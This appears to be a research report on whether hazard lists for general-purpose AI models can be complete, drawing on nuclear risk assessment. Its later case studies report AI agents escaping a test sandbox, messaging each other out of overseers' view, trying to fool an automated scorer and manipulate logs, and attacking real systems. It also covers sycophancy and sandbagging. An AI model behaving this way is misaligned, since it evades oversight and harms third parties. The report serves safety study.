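# Completeness of hazard identification for general-purpose AI models

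## What does it mean for a list of hazards to be complete?

Hazard identification is the stage of a risk assessment at which analysts list the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers do it for chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors, usually before anyone estimates how likely or severe each harm would be. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and work inside many different products, now do a version of it too. Later estimates cover only what is on the list. Completeness is the degree to which a list of hazards, or of the ways they lead to harm, includes those that matter to the decision.

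A hazard is a potential source of harm. In an AI model, it might be a capability, such as skill at breaking into computers, a behaviour, or a condition of use, such as access to a company's payment system. To take a simpler example, suppose a family wants to know how likely a serious house fire is in the coming year and lists three hazards: a pan of frying oil, the old wiring and a portable heater. A risk pathway is a chain of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. In one pathway, someone leaves the kitchen to answer the door, the oil overheats, a curtain catches and the fire spreads upstairs. A risk model is a structured set of such pathways, with or without probabilities. The family can use it to judge the fire risk in the house.

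The family's list omits the electric scooter that charges in the hall overnight, because nobody thought of it. The chance that its battery starts a fire is unlisted risk, the part of the total risk that comes from pathways absent from the risk model. The list also omits a meteorite strike. When the family decides whether the house is safe to sleep in, omitting the meteorite makes no difference but omitting the scooter may make a large one, which is why completeness is defined relative to the decision.

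### Risk as a set of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three things: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Each answer is a triplet, made up of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its consequence $x_i$. The risk is the whole set:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

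Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. They disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance the same score. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later adopted the triplets, as Siu (2020) recounts in *PRA and Risk-Informed Decision Making at the NRC*. The definition matters for completeness because it includes the list of scenarios. If the list omits a scenario, part of the risk itself is missing, however good the other probabilities are.

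Whether a list of hazards seems complete depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in for his letters carried no risk, and anyone who knew about the snake would have said the opposite. They conclude that risk is relative to the observer, and that "absolute risk" always turns out to be somebody else's perceived risk. It follows that the maker of a list cannot see what it lacks just by looking at it. The gap comes to light only when somebody with different knowledge points it out or the missing hazard causes harm.

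Kaplan and Garrick were answering critics of the Reactor Safety Study, completed in 1975. According to the NRC's *PRA Procedures Guide* of 1983, the study was the first major application of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which traces possible accidents through trees of events and failures and estimates how often each would occur. The critics objected that the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so no amount of care could make them trust the result. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that any analysis leaves scenarios out, but denied that this settles whether to build reactors, since any alternative needs a risk analysis with the same limitation. They are right, but the limitation may be larger for some options than for others, because people have had far more time to discover the unexpected hazards of an option that has been used for decades.

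They also extended the formalism. Each $s_i$ is a category ("pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes), so they added one more, $s_{N+1}$, for every scenario not otherwise on the list. With this "other" category the set becomes, in their phrase, "logically complete". They conceded that this looks like a trick, but argued that it turns an emotional worry into a question with a numerical answer, namely what probability the "other" category should have. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then applies to this category as to any other. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that no scenario in the category has happened yet, since it would otherwise be on the list.

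If the scooter has a 2% chance of starting a serious fire in any year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Ten quiet years therefore do little to distinguish this house from one with no such hazard. For a new system with a short record, the probability of "other" will depend mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand, though statisticians can also use other evidence, such as the overlap between independent searches. A quiet record is even less help in estimating the third member of the triplet, the consequences. Kaplan and Garrick show how to assess the frequency of scenarios nobody has thought of, but not how bad they would be.

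*Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in economics. In its test on December 2007, a fixed set of economic scenarios could not reproduce the reference forecast. A statistical "backstop" scenario can cover the outcomes that the others miss, but it is hard to explain because it has no clear economic interpretation. The paper's more useful advice is to find where the coverage fails and write new scenarios for that region. Economists can do this because they have a reference forecast to compare the scenarios with, but people listing the hazards of a new kind of system have no equivalent reference.

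In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) revised the definition by adding a small "c", for "complete", after the brackets around the triplets. The "c" meant that the set includes all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". That qualification is sensible, and it brings the definition close to completeness for a decision.

### Uncertainty about what the model leaves out

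The NRC has had to turn these ideas into instructions for reactor operators. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855), Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) set aside randomness, which a PRA already represents, and divide uncertainty from lack of knowledge into three kinds.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about input values, such as how often a component fails or an operator makes a mistake. Analysts express it as a probability distribution over each value and carry the distributions through the calculation. Model uncertainty arises when something can be represented in several ways and none is clearly more correct than the others. The behaviour of reactor coolant pump seals after cooling stops is a standard example. Analysts usually rerun the calculation under different assumptions to see how much the result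 changes. Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that the model omits. The 1983 guide already had separate headings for the three types, but used "data" where the newer document uses "parameter".

Drouin and colleagues split completeness uncertainty into known and unknown. A known gap is one the analysts are aware of. For example, a plant's probabilistic risk assessment may leave out earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. The team may have lacked the resources to model fires started by earthquakes, or believed that these fires contribute negligibly to risk. Specialists also agree that some factors, such as ageing equipment and the way an organisation works, affect risk, but they have no agreed method for including them in the assessment. An unknown gap is a contributor to risk that nobody has recognised.

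Drouin and colleagues' examples of known gaps include phenomena whose potential existence nobody has recognised, which would seem to be unknown gaps. The draft that the NRC issued for comment more clearly separated unrecognised phenomena from factors that analysts had identified without agreeing how to treat them. The distinction matters in practice because an analyst can deal with a known gap by extending the model, or by a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing item is too small to matter. Analysts cannot run a bounding analysis on an item they have not identified, so for those the NRC relies on other measures, such as safety margins.

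For frontier AI, *Dark Speculation* (2025) offers a related division of scenarios into the observed, the imagined, and the presently unknowable. It proposes that standing teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios, that insurance and risk analysts estimate a probability and a loss for each, and that the two groups repeat the exercise. Under assumptions about the cost of writing and evaluating scenarios, the paper shows that this gives better-calibrated estimates than observed history alone, which leaves out every catastrophe that has yet to happen. Each round moves some scenarios out of the unknowable category, but the procedure gives no sign of when that category is empty.

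### A sum with a missing term

The house example shows why completeness uncertainty needs its own category. In invented figures, frying oil has a 0.4% chance of causing a serious fire in a year, the wiring 0.3% and the heater 0.3%. The family adds these and reports a risk of 1%. Adding is a good approximation when the chances are small and independent (the exact chance of at least one fire is 0.997%), and the NRC accepts adding average results across independent hazards in Regulatory Guide 1.174, revised in January 2018. But if the scooter the family left out has a 2% chance of causing a fire, the true risk is about 3%, three times the reported figure.

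Suppose next that the family improves its measurements. An electrician tests the wiring, someone logs how often the pan is left alone, and the range around the estimate narrows from 0.5–2% to 0.9–1.1%. The estimate is still 1%, and the top of the range is now further from 3%. Measuring the oil, the wiring or the heater gives no information about the scooter. The narrower range may even do harm if it leads the family to stop looking for other hazards.

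The reported risk can mislead in the same way after repairs. If the family rewires the house, throws out the heater and stops frying food, the reported risk falls to zero, while the true risk falls by a third, to 2%.

Whether the omission matters depends on the decision. A family that would tolerate a 5% risk does the same thing with either figure, but one that would move out at 2% stays when it should leave. Similarly, under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a plant's operator need not fully model a missing group of hazards if it can demonstrate that the group would not alter the comparison with the NRC's acceptance guidelines. The operator can demonstrate this only for hazards it knows about. The guide describes a PRA as an assessment of "the identified risk", and the family's 1% likewise covers only the risk it has identified.

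### Outcomes, pathways and initiating causes

People may mean different things when they call a list of hazards complete, and Kaplan's account of how analysts find scenarios helps to separate these meanings. He starts from the "as-planned" scenario, in which everything goes right, and treats each risk scenario as a departure from it that begins with an initiating event and finishes in an end state. An analyst can start from an initiating event and draw a tree of everything that might follow, or start from an end state and draw a tree of everything that might lead there. Branches from different initiating events can arrive at the same end state.

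A list of hazards can be complete in its outcomes, in its initiating causes, or in the pathways between them. A family may care only about serious fires, so its list of outcomes is complete with one entry, but its list of causes may still lack the scooter battery. If the family adds the battery, it might still miss a pathway, such as smoke reaching the bedrooms before the fire blocks the hall. Its list of outcomes would also prove incomplete if someone mentioned carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler, which can kill without a fire.

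Outcomes are the easiest of the three to cover, because one broad term can include many of them. For example, "loss of control" over AI means roughly that people can no longer direct or stop a system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports 40 scenarios in the literature on this outcome, of which only 12 were concrete. Someone could rightly include "loss of control" in a list of AI hazards with very little idea of the steps that would lead to it.

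Even so, analysts do miss outcomes. Siu, an NRC adviser giving his own views, illustrates this with Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth who built wings of feathers and wax. Daedalus foresaw that flying too high would scorch the wings and flying too low would dampen them. Siu asks about other scenarios, such as a mid-air collision, and separately about the measures of harm, including whether anyone counted effects on the environment or culture, or unsanctioned uses of the wings.

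Siu's review of the Fukushima Daiichi accident shows the three kinds of gap at a real plant. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from outside power, the tsunami that followed knocked out the remaining supply, and several reactors suffered severe accidents. PRAs existed to estimate reactor core damage, but they covered its causes less well. Siu says that before 2011 analysts sometimes dismissed external floods, although a general approach to such hazards dated from the early 1980s and a storm had flooded the French plant at Le Blayais in 1999, disabling safety pumps. External flooding was therefore a known gap under the NRC's division.

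The assessments covered accident pathways even less completely. A typical American assessment of the time considered one reactor, running at power, with its own staff on site. At Fukushima, several reactors were in trouble at once, radiation and explosions hampered the work, and venting one containment was delayed until it was confirmed that people nearby had left. Conventional analyses also went straight from the loss of all power to core damage. In one American model of such a blackout, damage began after an hour, while Siu gives 52 hours for Fukushima's Unit 3 and 89 for Unit 2. The plants and conditions differ, so the comparison is rough. But an analysis that skips those hours also leaves out anything operators might have done in them, and Siu worries that this narrows the range of actions people train for.

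### Why one counterexample is enough

To call a list of hazards complete is to claim that it omits nothing important. If a list of fire hazards leaves out a scooter, a fire that starts in the scooter refutes the claim, and so does a neighbour who asks about the scooter before there is any fire. No single event could prove the list complete. An inspector may find that every entry is correct and still miss a gap, because finding one takes knowledge that the list's makers lacked. If the inspector has the same blind spot as the makers, the list will pass. A search that finds no gaps is some evidence of completeness, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a gap if one existed, which is hard to establish for unfamiliar kinds of hazard.

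A list of hazards can be proved complete for a closed description of a system. If an engineer describes a system as ten valves, each either open or shut, it has 1,024 possible states and a computer can examine every one. The proof applies only to the description, so it doesn't cover a valve that sticks halfway or a pipe that the drawing omits. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category makes a list logically complete in much the same way, by construction, but a family could add "other" to its list of fire hazards and still fail to identify a charging scooter as one.

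## Why are the hazards of a general-purpose model harder to list than those of a plant or a car?

Engineers can make useful lists of hazards for a plant or a car because five things are usually true: someone has described the design, the maker has stated what the product is for, it operates in a limited range of conditions, it behaves in service much as it did in testing, and people have run similar products before. None of these is ever perfectly true, and analysts missed accident pathways at Fukushima Daiichi despite having drawings and decades of comparable experience. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, 2026) accept that traditional safety engineering already copes with uncertain probabilities, fallible operators and gradual drift. They argue that plant engineers settle much of the uncertainty during design, whereas AI developers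 encounter it during testing and use.

### A described design

A plant's engineers can pick a valve on a drawing, ask what happens if it sticks, and trace the effect through the pipes it feeds. Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the component failures that could combine to cause it, both need a description of the system's parts and how they connect.

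Developers of large language models have nothing equivalent. They train a model on enormous amounts of text with a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and then test it to learn what it can do. They know its architecture in detail, but they cannot tell from the architecture whether the model can write malware.

A description of the model alone would not be enough to list its hazards, because its abilities also depend on its harness, the software that feeds it information and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, shows how large the effect can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness, which let it carry forward notes that it chose to keep. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, in a harness that preserved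 its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none.

A developer that listed hazards after testing a model in the standard harness would be describing a weaker system than a customer could build from the same model. The gap between the two was found on puzzle games, which are harmless, and it may be smaller on other tasks.

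### A stated intended use

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it handles frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the main safeguard may be a way to disable the robot before they start work. The same robot therefore needs a different list of hazards at each site. Even a car part is hard to assess without knowing how it will be used. One of the three advised on an electric motor that a carmaker could fit to every wheel or only at the rear, and found it harder to analyse all the possible arrangements than a single design.

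The developer of a general-purpose model cannot state a single use for it. McDermid and colleagues point out that an AI system able to run extra copies of itself might do so to make pictures of cats, to search for signs of cancer, or to do harm, and that nobody can judge the risk without knowing the application. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. That seems too strong, because a model that cannot write working malware is safer in that respect wherever people use it. But a hazard list made for the model alone does leave out whatever its users contribute to a pathway to harm.

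Safety standards call for makers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that some AI developers publish documents setting out a model's intended uses and limits, but adoption is uneven and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a failure of implementation, meaning that people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it, so some of the incompleteness is avoidable. One company scored 4% for risk modelling in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It got partial credit for promising to check whether a system could cause harm in "special use cases", but it did not commit to tracing the steps that lead to harm.

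Even a more diligent developer would face a great many users. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. It also cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools to help with cyber operations. Developers had listed hacking as a category of misuse, but the category doesn't specify which targets, tools and methods people will choose.

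### A bounded operating environment

The maker of a self-driving car can specify the roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive itself. The limits of a general-purpose model's environment are much less clear. A company may fine-tune someone else's model (train it further for a particular purpose), connect it to a third company's database and sell the result to a hospital. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list such dependencies or say who is responsible for each connection, which leaves blind spots where the components join. They class this as a mismatch with established risk management, so applying the established procedures more thoroughly may not fix it.

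Hazards are hardest to list for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), decentralised distribution makes it harder to track where a model has spread and how people use it, and so to identify all its risks. A developer that learns of a new hazard may also be unable to withdraw the model.

The environment increasingly includes other AI agents, systems that act with some independence. Most current assessments test one model in isolation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, and methods for testing many agents together remain underdeveloped. Testing one program at a time can miss hazards that arise when programs interact. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, recalls the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when leading American share indices fell abruptly, erasing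 almost $1 trillion in market value, and rebounded within half an hour. Investigators traced the crash to one large sell order and the selling by high-frequency trading algorithms that followed, though each algorithm might have looked unremarkable alone.

### Stable behaviour

Aircraft makers freeze software after certification, so the test results still apply to the software that flies. But AI developers keep retraining their models and giving them new tools. A business that builds on another company's model may receive an update without notice, and its hazard analysis is then based on the old version.

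A system's capabilities may change even when its model does not. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the company's puzzlement at the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had already released. The scores tripled when OpenAI switched on one setting that retained the model's reasoning and another that compressed long conversations. With both settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious motive to investigate a disappointing score, but a developer has less reason to do so when its model does badly on a test of dangerous skills.

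*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates further training that makes a model more reliable at something it could already do occasionally (elicitation) from further training that extends what it can do at all (creation). Although this distinction concerns training, OpenAI's two settings fit the idea of elicitation because they left the model unchanged. A developer could in principle find a capability of this kind before release by testing more thoroughly, but it cannot find one that a customer will create later by fine-tuning, so it also has to ask what other people could add. Both problems have become more pressing because, as Bengio and colleagues report, improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

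Users also change their behaviour. If a model refuses a request, the user can rephrase it or ask the model to play a character who would answer. Lee and colleagues give this kind of role-play as an example of a problem that appears only when testers imitate real use. Even such tests may mislead, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

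### Experience with similar systems

Carmakers can consult a century of accident records, but the record for AI is short and comes from systems that developers have since replaced with more capable ones. Public databases of AI incidents help somewhat, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that many rely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent events that attracted attention and under-represent common or severe ones. Developers also have little evidence of how well their safeguards work, since many of the safeguards are new.

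Published taxonomies of AI risks can draw attention to hazards that a team has overlooked, but Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that they can also give a false impression of completeness. Their review suggests that gaps tend to occur in the context of use and in affordances (what a system's tools and access allow it to do), the sources of risk that the robot and the two harnesses illustrate. Many companies' safety frameworks pay less systematic attention to these than to a model's capabilities, such as skill in weapons development, and its tendencies, such as deliberately doing badly in tests.

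### The argument from few outcomes and shared steps

However, even if the pathways to harm are unlimited, there may be few severe outcomes, and many pathways may pass through the same small set of steps. An analyst could then identify nearly all the hazards by listing those outcomes and steps, without foreseeing every prompt, harness or customer.

The family in the house can use this reasoning. It has overlooked the scooter that charges in the hall, but if it fits a fire door between the hall and the stairs, the door protects the bedrooms from a scooter fire as well as a kitchen fire. In general, if $H$ is a severe harm and $S$ is a step on the way to it, then

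$$P(H) \le P(S) + P(H \text{ without } S)$$

If the harm cannot happen without the step $S$, the probability of $S$ is an upper limit on the probability of the harm by any route, including routes nobody has imagined. So although analysts cannot bound a single hazard they have not identified, they can bound a whole group of unidentified pathways, provided that all of them pass through $S$. But saying that they all do is itself a claim of completeness, and the limit does not cover any pathway that avoids $S$.

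The argument largely holds for biological weapons. Chin wrote in September 2025 that there were no credible claims of AI models suggesting previously unknown routes to such weapons, and that AI mainly made steps in the existing chain easier. An attacker still has to design, produce and release a biological agent, whatever model or harness helped. Researchers disagree about how much language models help, but that affects the probability of the steps, not the list of steps. The list has also been useful in practice. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The argument would weaken if a model found a route that bypassed one of the steps.

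*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers analyze the pathways to harm themselves and compare their analysis with the developer's, because a credible pathway that does not need the capabilities the developer tested for weakens the developer's argument.

The number of severe outcomes also depends on the threshold for severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety work that counts only catastrophes, which one influential definition puts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Such work leaves out the psychological harm that sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, might cause. A regulator concerned with chatbot users' mental health may therefore find serious gaps in a list that covers every mass-casualty hazard.

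Even among catastrophes, the argument fails for gradual loss of control. In the pathway that Chin sketches, people adopt capable AI systems because they are useful, employers replace workers with them, and people who can no longer earn a living lose their autonomy. Many systems contribute, and no single event defines the catastrophe. The outcome is already on the list, and its pathways share a step, the widespread use of AI. But the probability of that step is close to one, so it puts no useful upper limit on the probability of the catastrophe, and most people want the step to happen. Chin therefore assigns much of the remedy to whoever manages AI's integration into society and makes sure that people's needs are met, which is largely outside a model developer's control.

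## Which harms did developers' lists miss, and had anyone foreseen them?

Several large AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the severe risks they look for in their models. When a model causes harm, anyone can check whether its developer's framework listed the hazard. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public documentation for this: a sycophantic update to ChatGPT, a wave of sexualised images from the Grok chatbot, break-ins by AI agents during tests at OpenAI and at Anthropic, and a laboratory finding about what narrow training does to a model. More careful lists would not have helped much if nobody could have foreseen these harms, but if people had foreseen them, the fault lies in how developers wrote or used their lists.

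A hazard list can fail in four ways, which the example of the family with the electric scooter illustrates. A battery fire is unforeseen if nobody anywhere had described one. It is omitted if the fire brigade had been handing out leaflets about batteries but the family never listed the scooter. It is neglected if the family listed the scooter, decided that a fire was unlikely and kept charging it in the hall. The family may also have listed the scooter with the wrong pathway. In that case, it expects a fire only during charging and fits a timer to the plug, but the battery ignites hours after the timer has cut the power.

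An unforeseen hazard is one that nobody had thought of. The people who made a list may not have thought of an omitted hazard either, but they could have learned of it by reading or asking.

### A behaviour that OpenAI had already named

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained the failure on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

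OpenAI had revised its list of severe risks just before the rollout. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, has three "tracked" categories, for which OpenAI sets thresholds and prepares safeguards: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also has five "research" categories, which OpenAI studies but does not yet track: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. Neither group includes sycophancy. The closest category in the previous version was persuasion, which OpenAI removed, saying in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle it through other means such as the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave.

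The Model Spec, however, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI staff had also been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not turned any of this into a test that an update had to pass. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its evaluations of the model's own misbehaviour more to track overall progress. Some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI launched it.

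OpenAI had not worked out how the sycophancy would come about. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The harm also depended on how people used ChatGPT. Many had started asking it for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says had not been a primary focus.

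Sycophancy is best described as a neglected harm, because OpenAI had named it and disapproved of it but had not tested for it. Someone who counts only the *Preparedness Framework* as OpenAI's list would call it an omission. OpenAI could fairly reply that the framework is reserved for catastrophes and that other parts of its safety work cover lesser harms, but the part that covered sycophancy included no test for it.

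### Images that the law already covered

In January 2026 there was a public outcry after users of the social network X prompted Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Most of those pictured were women, and some were children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Faces Second UK Probe for Grok Sexualized Images* (2026). The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", Computer Weekly reported.

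xAI published a new version of its risk list in the same week. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, covers two major categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The company had used the same two in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) the previous August. A generous reader could file the images under malicious use, in which case xAI neglected the hazard. A stricter reader would say that a heading so broad identifies nothing in particular, and would call it an omission.

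The hazard had been foreseen on either reading. The UK passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, and on 12 January 2026 Ofcom, which enforces it, opened an investigation into whether X had complied (Ofcom, 2026). Images of undressed people may count as intimate image abuse under the Act. One of Ofcom's questions is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026).

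Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) quotes one public defence of Grok, that adversarial prompts might sometimes make it do "something unexpected". That is hard to accept, because Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that rates technology for families, dates the spread of Grok's nonconsensual deepfakes to the summer of 2025. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Canada's Privacy Commissioner later concluded that xAI had failed to put appropriate safeguards in place from the outset. The same article quotes a company filing, made after the scandal, that lists "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" among the risks of Grok's more permissive modes.

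### An escape that OpenAI had listed

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not intend to release, could find and exploit software flaws. The tests ran in an isolated environment, without some of the usual safeguards, so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Agents running on the models escaped the environment, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of automated agents acting offensively as a group without authorisation.

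OpenAI's list came close to describing this outcome. In the *Preparedness Framework*, the company warned that models able to work for long periods without direction and get past technical limits, such as sandboxing (running a program in a sealed-off environment) or monitoring, could compromise its ability to track every other risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote before the attack to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, has a loss-of-control category that includes a model evading its developer's controls and conduct that would be theft if a person did it.

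OpenAI did much less about these entries than about biological weapons. Long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards were only research categories. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, most of the tiers for loss of control were "exploratory", and the process covered models in internal use only "in some cases". To become a tracked category, a capability has to meet five criteria: it must have a plausible causal pathway to harm, be measurable, threaten severe harm, make possible something people could not do with the tools of about 2021, and lead to harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria are a reasonable way to set priorities, but requiring a plausible pathway and a working measurement also excludes the hazards that people understand least.

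*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an outside commentary on the web forum LessWrong, objected to the demotion of long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, arguing that autonomy was emerging rapidly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the same forum, approved of the research categories but expressed concern that models would undermine safeguards and that this might be hard to notice.

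Neither commentary described anything like the actual pathway. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and return a hidden piece of data as proof. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's attempts, and some of these may be impossible. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for other ways to pass. They began leaving each other messages in a shared service that supplied them with software, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the unsolved 22%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

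OpenAI let three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine the agents' behaviour on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt came from the safety group Redwood Research. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

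The *Preparedness Framework* mostly describes what a single model can do, or what it can do for a person. It does mention collusion, but its example is a model colluding with the models that oversee it, whereas in July the agents cooperated with their peers. Tests of single models may also have been falsely reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card*, a safety report on the released models, said that Sol had been unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. After July, OpenAI wrote that agents working together could successfully attack hardened production systems. Both statements can be true, because the unreleased prototype did most of the work, but the earlier one was a poor guide to what Sol might take part in.

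All this points to the wrong pathway as the explanation, but the weeks before the attack also make a good case for neglect. An agent in training tried to compromise the shared service on 8 May. By 26 May other agents had used the service to get onto the internet, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. After an outage on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They repaired it and reported the flaw to its maker, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The events that led to the break-in began the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

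The July outage was a warning, but responders treated it as a weakness in one service and fixed that weakness. The agents soon found another way to exchange messages. Leaders in charge of incident response had not known that agents were cooperating through the service, or had not understood what that meant.

OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This is partly fair, because no list could include every combination of circumstances. But "rare" is hard to reconcile with the company's own review of its training records. Cheating and unauthorised probing of computer systems had both become more common during training that contributed to the main model, and in some cases had earned the model a reward. The company's main lesson for security teams is to stop assuming that sophisticated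 attacks need continuous human direction, but its own definition of long-range autonomy had described attacks without human direction fifteen months earlier.

Even after the event, the two reports differ about why the agents did it. OpenAI says that they wanted to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already work out the answers and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If they are right, hiding the answers better would do little to prevent such an attack. Their evidence has limits, because they spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts.

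In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she was "very wrong" about when the investigation began: the scale, the amount of messaging, the agents' goals, their willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and their attempts to manipulate logs. She is a specialist and already knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, but she was surprised by how it happened.

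### A test range with an open door

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs, which followed OpenAI's disclosure. In six runs, about one in 23,500, a Claude model had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

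Each model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner, the models did have access, and neither company knew. The models mostly thought the real systems were part of the exercise. In one scenario, the invented target had the same name as a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but did not stop. The newest model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

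Anthropic knew that a model skilled at hacking could do damage, so it meant to keep the tests contained, but it misjudged how the damage could happen. It writes that a test range with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", and that it needs to change how it models such threats. The damage came from a model that treated a false statement in its instructions as true and did as it was asked. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and no malicious user was involved.

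It is reasonable to classify this miss as a wrong pathway, but the case for calling it neglect is stronger than it was for OpenAI. An unintended network connection is one of the first things a security engineer would look for, and OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier that Anthropic's models never faced. Anthropic says it would have helped to check the routes to the internet beforehand and monitor the logs.

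### The best candidate for an unforeseen hazard

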